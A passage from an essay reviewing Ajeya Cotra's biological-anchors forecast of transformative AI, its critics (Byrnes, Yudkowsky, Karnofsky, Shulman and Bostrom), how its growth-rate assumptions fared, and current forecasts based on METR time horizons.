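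Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design such a model. It would perform about 13 million operations per parameter per second of experience, while she expected an ordinary network to perform between 0.1 and 1,000. If a design like this were easy to find, she reasoned, developers would already have used it to save money. She also checked the idea on mice, whose genome is about as long as ours. She assumed that a network with a tenth of a mouse's computing power could learn new video games as fast as people do. Training such a network on one hour-long episode for each byte of the mouse genome should have cost less than $3 million in 2020, but nobody had trained one.

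She found a weaker reading of the anchor more plausible, in which developers might train an ordinary large network mostly on short tasks, and the size of the genome might indicate how much of the training has to involve long tasks.

### Should the genome correspond to parameters?

Byrnes objected that Cotra had matched the genome with the wrong part of an AI system. People learn during their lives, so an adult's synapses hold far more information than the genome specifies. He thought the synapses should correspond to a network's parameters, and the genome to the learning algorithm and the hyperparameters, which are settings that people choose before training, such as the number of layers.

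| In biology | Cotra's genome anchor | Byrnes's comparison |
|---|---|---|
| The genome | The network's parameters | The learning algorithm and its hyperparameters |
| One lifetime of learning | One training episode | One complete training run |
| Many generations of evolution | One complete training run | Researchers' repeated attempts to find good settings |

This is again the distinction between design information and learned information, and it changes the estimate a great deal. Byrnes guessed that researchers might need 10 to 100 complete runs to find good settings, though he admitted that he had no particular basis for those numbers. If each run took the 10^28 FLOP of Cotra's lifetime anchor, the total would be 10^29 to 10^30 FLOP. Her genome anchor is 3,000 to 30,000 times larger. Another reader of her draft judged by eye that the change would bring the chance of transformative AI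 by 2035 to about 50%, if the rest of her model stayed the same.

The totals would be lower still if a run took only as much computation as a brain does. Cotra's unadjusted figure for 32 years of a human brain is

10^15 FLOP per second × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so Olmo 3's pretraining also used about 10^24 FLOP. Olmo 3 is not a general AI, which supports Cotra's decision to multiply the figure for the brain by 1,000, at least for today's methods.

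Byrnes's comparison fits how developers work better than Cotra's does. Ai2's researchers chose their settings in trial runs much smaller than the full run, and developers usually train their largest model only once. But Byrnes's figure of 10 to 100 runs applies only if researchers already have roughly the right learning algorithm. If a run only showed whether a design worked, a hundred runs would supply at most 100 bits. Researchers would have to work out the rest of the design from reasoning, small experiments and partial results, and how much work that takes depends on how much better a partly correct design performs than a wrong one.

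Karpathy described pretraining as a crude form of evolution. This gives Cotra some support, because a pretrained model's parameters would then serve part of the genome's function. Byrnes conceded that the truth lies somewhere between the two comparisons, though he thought it much closer to his own.

### Yudkowsky's critique and Karnofsky's reply

Yudkowsky rejected the whole method in a 2021 essay. A brain runs on about 20 watts, he noted, but nobody would forecast general AI for the year when engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. Brains and computers use energy in such different ways that we can infer almost nothing about one's energy needs from the other's. He thought the same was true of computation, because how much a general AI needs depends on what its designers know, and we can't infer what they will know in 2030 or 2050 from the amount a brain uses.

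Yudkowsky's precedent was a 1988 estimate by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who calculated that the brain performs about 10^13 operations per second and expected supercomputers to match it by 2010. They passed that speed several years early, and no general AI followed. Moravec had counted the computation needed to run a mind but not the computation needed to train one. Cotra counted both, but Yudkowsky expected that she had missed something else, most likely a new method that would make her curves irrelevant. He also thought general AI would probably arrive well before her median date of about 2050, because researchers who found that existing methods needed too much computation would look for better ones.

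Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's two chief executives, replied that most of this criticism was aimed at assumptions Cotra hadn't made. She asked how much computation would be enough if developers built AI by enlarging the networks of 2020, and when they could afford it, but she didn't claim that they would build it that way. Karnofsky thought her method was mainly useful for showing that some extremely expensive ways of training an AI would probably become affordable this century. If developers found a better way to train one, that would only make the date earlier.

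On this reading, Cotra's figures are rough upper limits, and most of Yudkowsky's examples don't refute them. Moravec's figure could not have been an upper limit, because it left out training. But an upper limit is useful only if the compute-heavy method would work, and the evidence for that comes mainly from evolution.

### Evolution as an upper limit

For her evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that the average animal since the first neurons was about as simple as a nematode worm, performing 10^4 FLOP per second, and that 10^21 such animals were alive at any time:

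10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP per second = 10^41 FLOP

The blogger Scott Alexander gives this anchor as 10^45 in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), but that isn't Cotra's number. Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, attribute it to Ege Erdil, who divided the energy that the Earth has received from the Sun by the minimum energy that physics allows for a computation. Living things are far less efficient than that. Ahuja and Schmidt got 6 × 10^40 when they used the efficiency of the human brain instead, and 2 × 10^40 when they used that of the human body, both slightly below Cotra's estimate.

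Both calculations cover the animals but not the world they lived in. Jennifer Lin and Nuño Sempere pointed out that repeating evolution on a computer would also require simulating an environment. Sempere's lowest estimate for this was 5 × 10^27 FLOP, which would add almost nothing to 10^41. But simulating the whole Earth down to its molecules would take about 10^60 FLOP, according to another estimate that Ahuja and Schmidt collected. The evolution anchor therefore depends on a fairly crude environment being good enough.

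Cotra had good reasons to expect developers to do better than evolution. At 10^25 FLOP per second, all the world's nervous systems perform in a hundredth of a second as much computation as went into AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing program. That was enough for AlphaStar to become a very strong player of a complicated game. Evolving populations were also far larger than necessary, and luck often decided which animals survived. Cotra estimated about a 90% chance that 10^41 FLOP or less would be enough.

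This argument also assumes that a second run of evolution would produce intelligence again. In *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), Shulman and Bostrom examined whether our existence is evidence for that assumption. Suppose that the universe contains 10^20 planets like the early Earth. Intelligent life might evolve on one in ten of them, or on one in 10^15. In either case some planets produce it, and everyone who asks the question lives on one of those planets. We would therefore observe that intelligence evolved here whether such success was common or extremely rare.

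How much this weakens the argument depends on how we should reason from our own existence, which is disputed. Under the self-sampling assumption, we reason as if we were a random pick from the observers who actually exist. In a universe this large, our existence then gives no reason to think that intelligence evolves easily. The self-indication assumption also gives more weight to hypotheses on which more observers exist, so it would favour the hypothesis that intelligence is common by a factor of 10^14. Many philosophers distrust this second assumption because it makes us almost certain that the universe is full of observers before we have looked at any of it.

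Shulman and Bostrom also looked for evidence that doesn't depend on this dispute. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived more than 500 million years ago and had at most a very simple nervous system. Octopuses later evolved memory and problem-solving separately from vertebrates. We could have existed without clever octopuses, so the selection effect doesn't explain them. This suggests evolution can get from simple nerves to fairly flexible behaviour without extraordinary luck. But octopuses don't have language or science, so they are weak evidence about the last part of the path to humans. Our shared ancestor may also have had some unusual feature that made intelligence possible in both lines.

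Timing also gives a clue to how many hard steps came after nervous systems evolved. A step is hard if it would normally take much longer than a planet remains habitable. On the rare planets where several hard steps all succeed in time, they are scattered at random through the available period, however difficult each one was. Nervous systems are about 600 million years old. If our ancestors had to pass four hard steps in about four billion years, the last of which produced human intelligence, the chance of evolution getting from the first nerves to humans that fast is about 39% with only one hard step after nerves, 6% with two and 0.3% with three.

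The timing therefore counts against a long series of unlikely events in the evolution of the brain, but it can't rule out just one such event, even one that happens on only one planet in a trillion. According to Ahuja and Schmidt, Erdil thought that allowing for this kind of luck could raise the evolution anchor by up to a factor of a million, to 10^47 FLOP.

Engineers might be able to use reasoning to get past a step that was hard for evolution, so we can't infer how hard the problem is for them directly from evolution's success or its luck.

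### How the forecasts fared

Many readers in 2020 thought Cotra's median of about 2050 was early. By 2022 she had moved it to 2040, and by 2026, according to Alexander, most forecasts ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s. He wanted to know why a model with so many reasonable assumptions had given such a late date.

The main error was in the growth rate of effective compute, which is the amount of computation available for training multiplied by the improvement in how efficiently algorithms use it. Alexander used a 2025 review by John Crox, which compared the growth that earlier forecasters had expected with data and projections from Epoch AI. According to Alexander, effective compute grew 3.6-fold each year in Cotra's model but about 10.7-fold in reality. By his figures, actual computation alone grew 3.6-fold each year, and better algorithms supplied the remaining factor of about three.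 Over six years, the difference between the modeled and actual rates compounds to a factor of nearly 700.

Cotra had been fairly close on spending and the price of computation, but she had little evidence about algorithms, and said so. Her main source, a study of image recognition, found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 network, had halved every 16 months. She expected slower progress on a transformative model because researchers couldn't measure that progress directly, and for the genome anchor she assumed that the requirement would halve every three years. A threefold improvement each year halves the requirement in less than eight months. Alexander's explanation is that matching an old network had become an easy problem with few large improvements left to find, while the frontier had much more room for improvement.

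We can now use both growth rates to see how much the estimates of information matter. The table shows how long growth at a constant rate would take to offset each change to the genome anchor, assuming that the number of training episodes is proportional to the number of bytes.

| Change to the genome anchor | Change in FLOP | Years at 3.6-fold growth | Years at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
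| Count only constrained DNA (83 MB) | 9 times less | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| Count only the lowest estimate of the brain's share (8 MB) | 94 times less | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| Replace it with 10 to 100 runs of the lifetime anchor | 3,000 to 30,000 times less | 6 to 8 | 3 to 4 |
| Replace it with the evolution anchor | 30 million times more | 14 | 7 |

The long dispute over how much of our DNA does anything would shift this forecast by a few years at most. The growth rate matters more. GPT-3, the largest language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train. Effective compute has to grow by a factor of 3 × 10^10 to get from there to the genome anchor, which takes until 2039 at one rate and until 2030 at the other. (Cotra's overall date was later than 2039 because she gave most of the weight to more expensive anchors and expected spending to grow more slowly after 2025.)

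The genome anchor also barely affected her final result. Alexander found that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, so a forecaster who used only the anchor based on a brain-sized network with episodes of hours or days would get almost the same date.

Correcting the growth rates improves the forecast considerably. In 2023 Tom Davidson published a version of Cotra's model in which AI speeds up its own development, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. When Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's model, the date became 2030. Alexander took this as a sign that the method was mostly sound and that the forecast had been wrong because of one badly estimated input.

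That conclusion is too generous. General AI in Cotra's sense hasn't arrived, so the corrected date agrees only with other people's forecasts. A model with this many adjustable inputs can usually reproduce the current consensus once someone knows which input to change. In 2022, the researcher Marius Hobbhahn made a more useful criticism, that Cotra treated quantities such as the speed of algorithmic progress as single numbers when she should have given each a range. As a result, her model gave less than a 10% chance to dates that most forecasters now consider likely.

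A reader named David Schneider-Joseph found another weakness, which Alexander passed on in *Open Thread 422*. To estimate how far AI algorithms lagged behind the brain, Cotra compared other inventions with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these comparisons don't depend on the state of AI in 2020, so they would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040. Yet Cotra's forecast counts algorithmic progress from 2020. Moving that starting point by 20 years changes the requirements about a hundredfold if they halve every three years, and by a factor of more than a billion if algorithms improve threefold every year.

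One critic of Alexander's review defended Yudkowsky's view that the method never had a sound basis. Multiplying rough guesses can work well when each guess is nearly right. If five inputs are each off by a factor of two in random directions, the product will typically be off by a factor of about 2^√5, or 4.7. But this doesn't apply to an input that has no real connection to the answer, and the critic thought the total computation of the world's nematodes was one. Averaging several such inputs doesn't help, because the average is only as good as the reasoning behind them.

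The critic and Alexander also disagreed about whether models that reason at length before answering, which became common from 2024, were the kind of new method that Yudkowsky had expected to upset the forecast. The critic thought they were, while Alexander thought the change was too small to count. Long reasoning did make models much more useful for a given amount of training, which Cotra's forecasting model didn't allow for. But it costs money every time someone uses the model, so developers can't extend it indefinitely as a substitute for training.

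Yudkowsky was right that 2050 was too late a forecast, and Cotra was right that progress would come mainly from more computation and steadily better algorithms. Kurzweil's date of 2029 is now within the range of ordinary forecasts, although he expected scientists to achieve general intelligence by reverse-engineering the brain.

### What current forecasts rest on

Now that forecasters can measure what AI models do, most extrapolate from those measurements rather than from the genome or the brain. The most widely used measure is the time horizon, from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. GPT-4, from 2023, had a time horizon of a few minutes. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude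 Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that measurements beyond 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

The forecast date depends on how fast the time horizon doubles and how long it must get. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, compared with about seven months since 2019. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used a doubling time of four to four and a half months in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026). According to Alexander, the group guesses that AI could start to speed up its own development substantially once it can handle tasks of a few weeks to a few months.

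From 16 hours in March 2026, the horizon would have to double about three times to reach three working weeks and about five times to reach three working months. If it doubles every four months, models would reach the first level in spring 2027 and the second in late 2027. If it doubles every seven months, they would reach them in late 2027 and early 2029. These dates assume that researchers will keep finding the missing design information at the rate they have so far, and that success on METR's tasks carries over to real work. They don't require an estimate of how much information is still missing.

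People who trust these trends give early dates. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated about a 30% chance that an AI system would build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2027, and a 60% chance by the end of 2028 (The Decoder, *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans...*, May 2026). His company sells AI, but others without that interest also expect general AI fairly soon. In July 2026, the median forecast among about 1,900 forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus was that the first general AI system would arrive in October 2032.

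The Forecasting Research Institute got much later dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). Its median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that general AI exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. Part of the gap comes from the institute's definition, which requires a system to be better than nine out of ten professionals in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. That is much harder than doing most AI research.

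Forecasters who expect slower progress also doubt that the inputs can keep growing. Ten more years of 3.6-fold annual growth would multiply the computation used for training by about 370,000, and falling chip prices would offset only part of the added cost. The philosopher Toby Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", according to a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his work. If he is right, the horizon could stop doubling every few months before it reaches the length that matters. However, the Forecasting Research Institute concluded from recent benchmark results that its own median expert was substantially underestimating progress.
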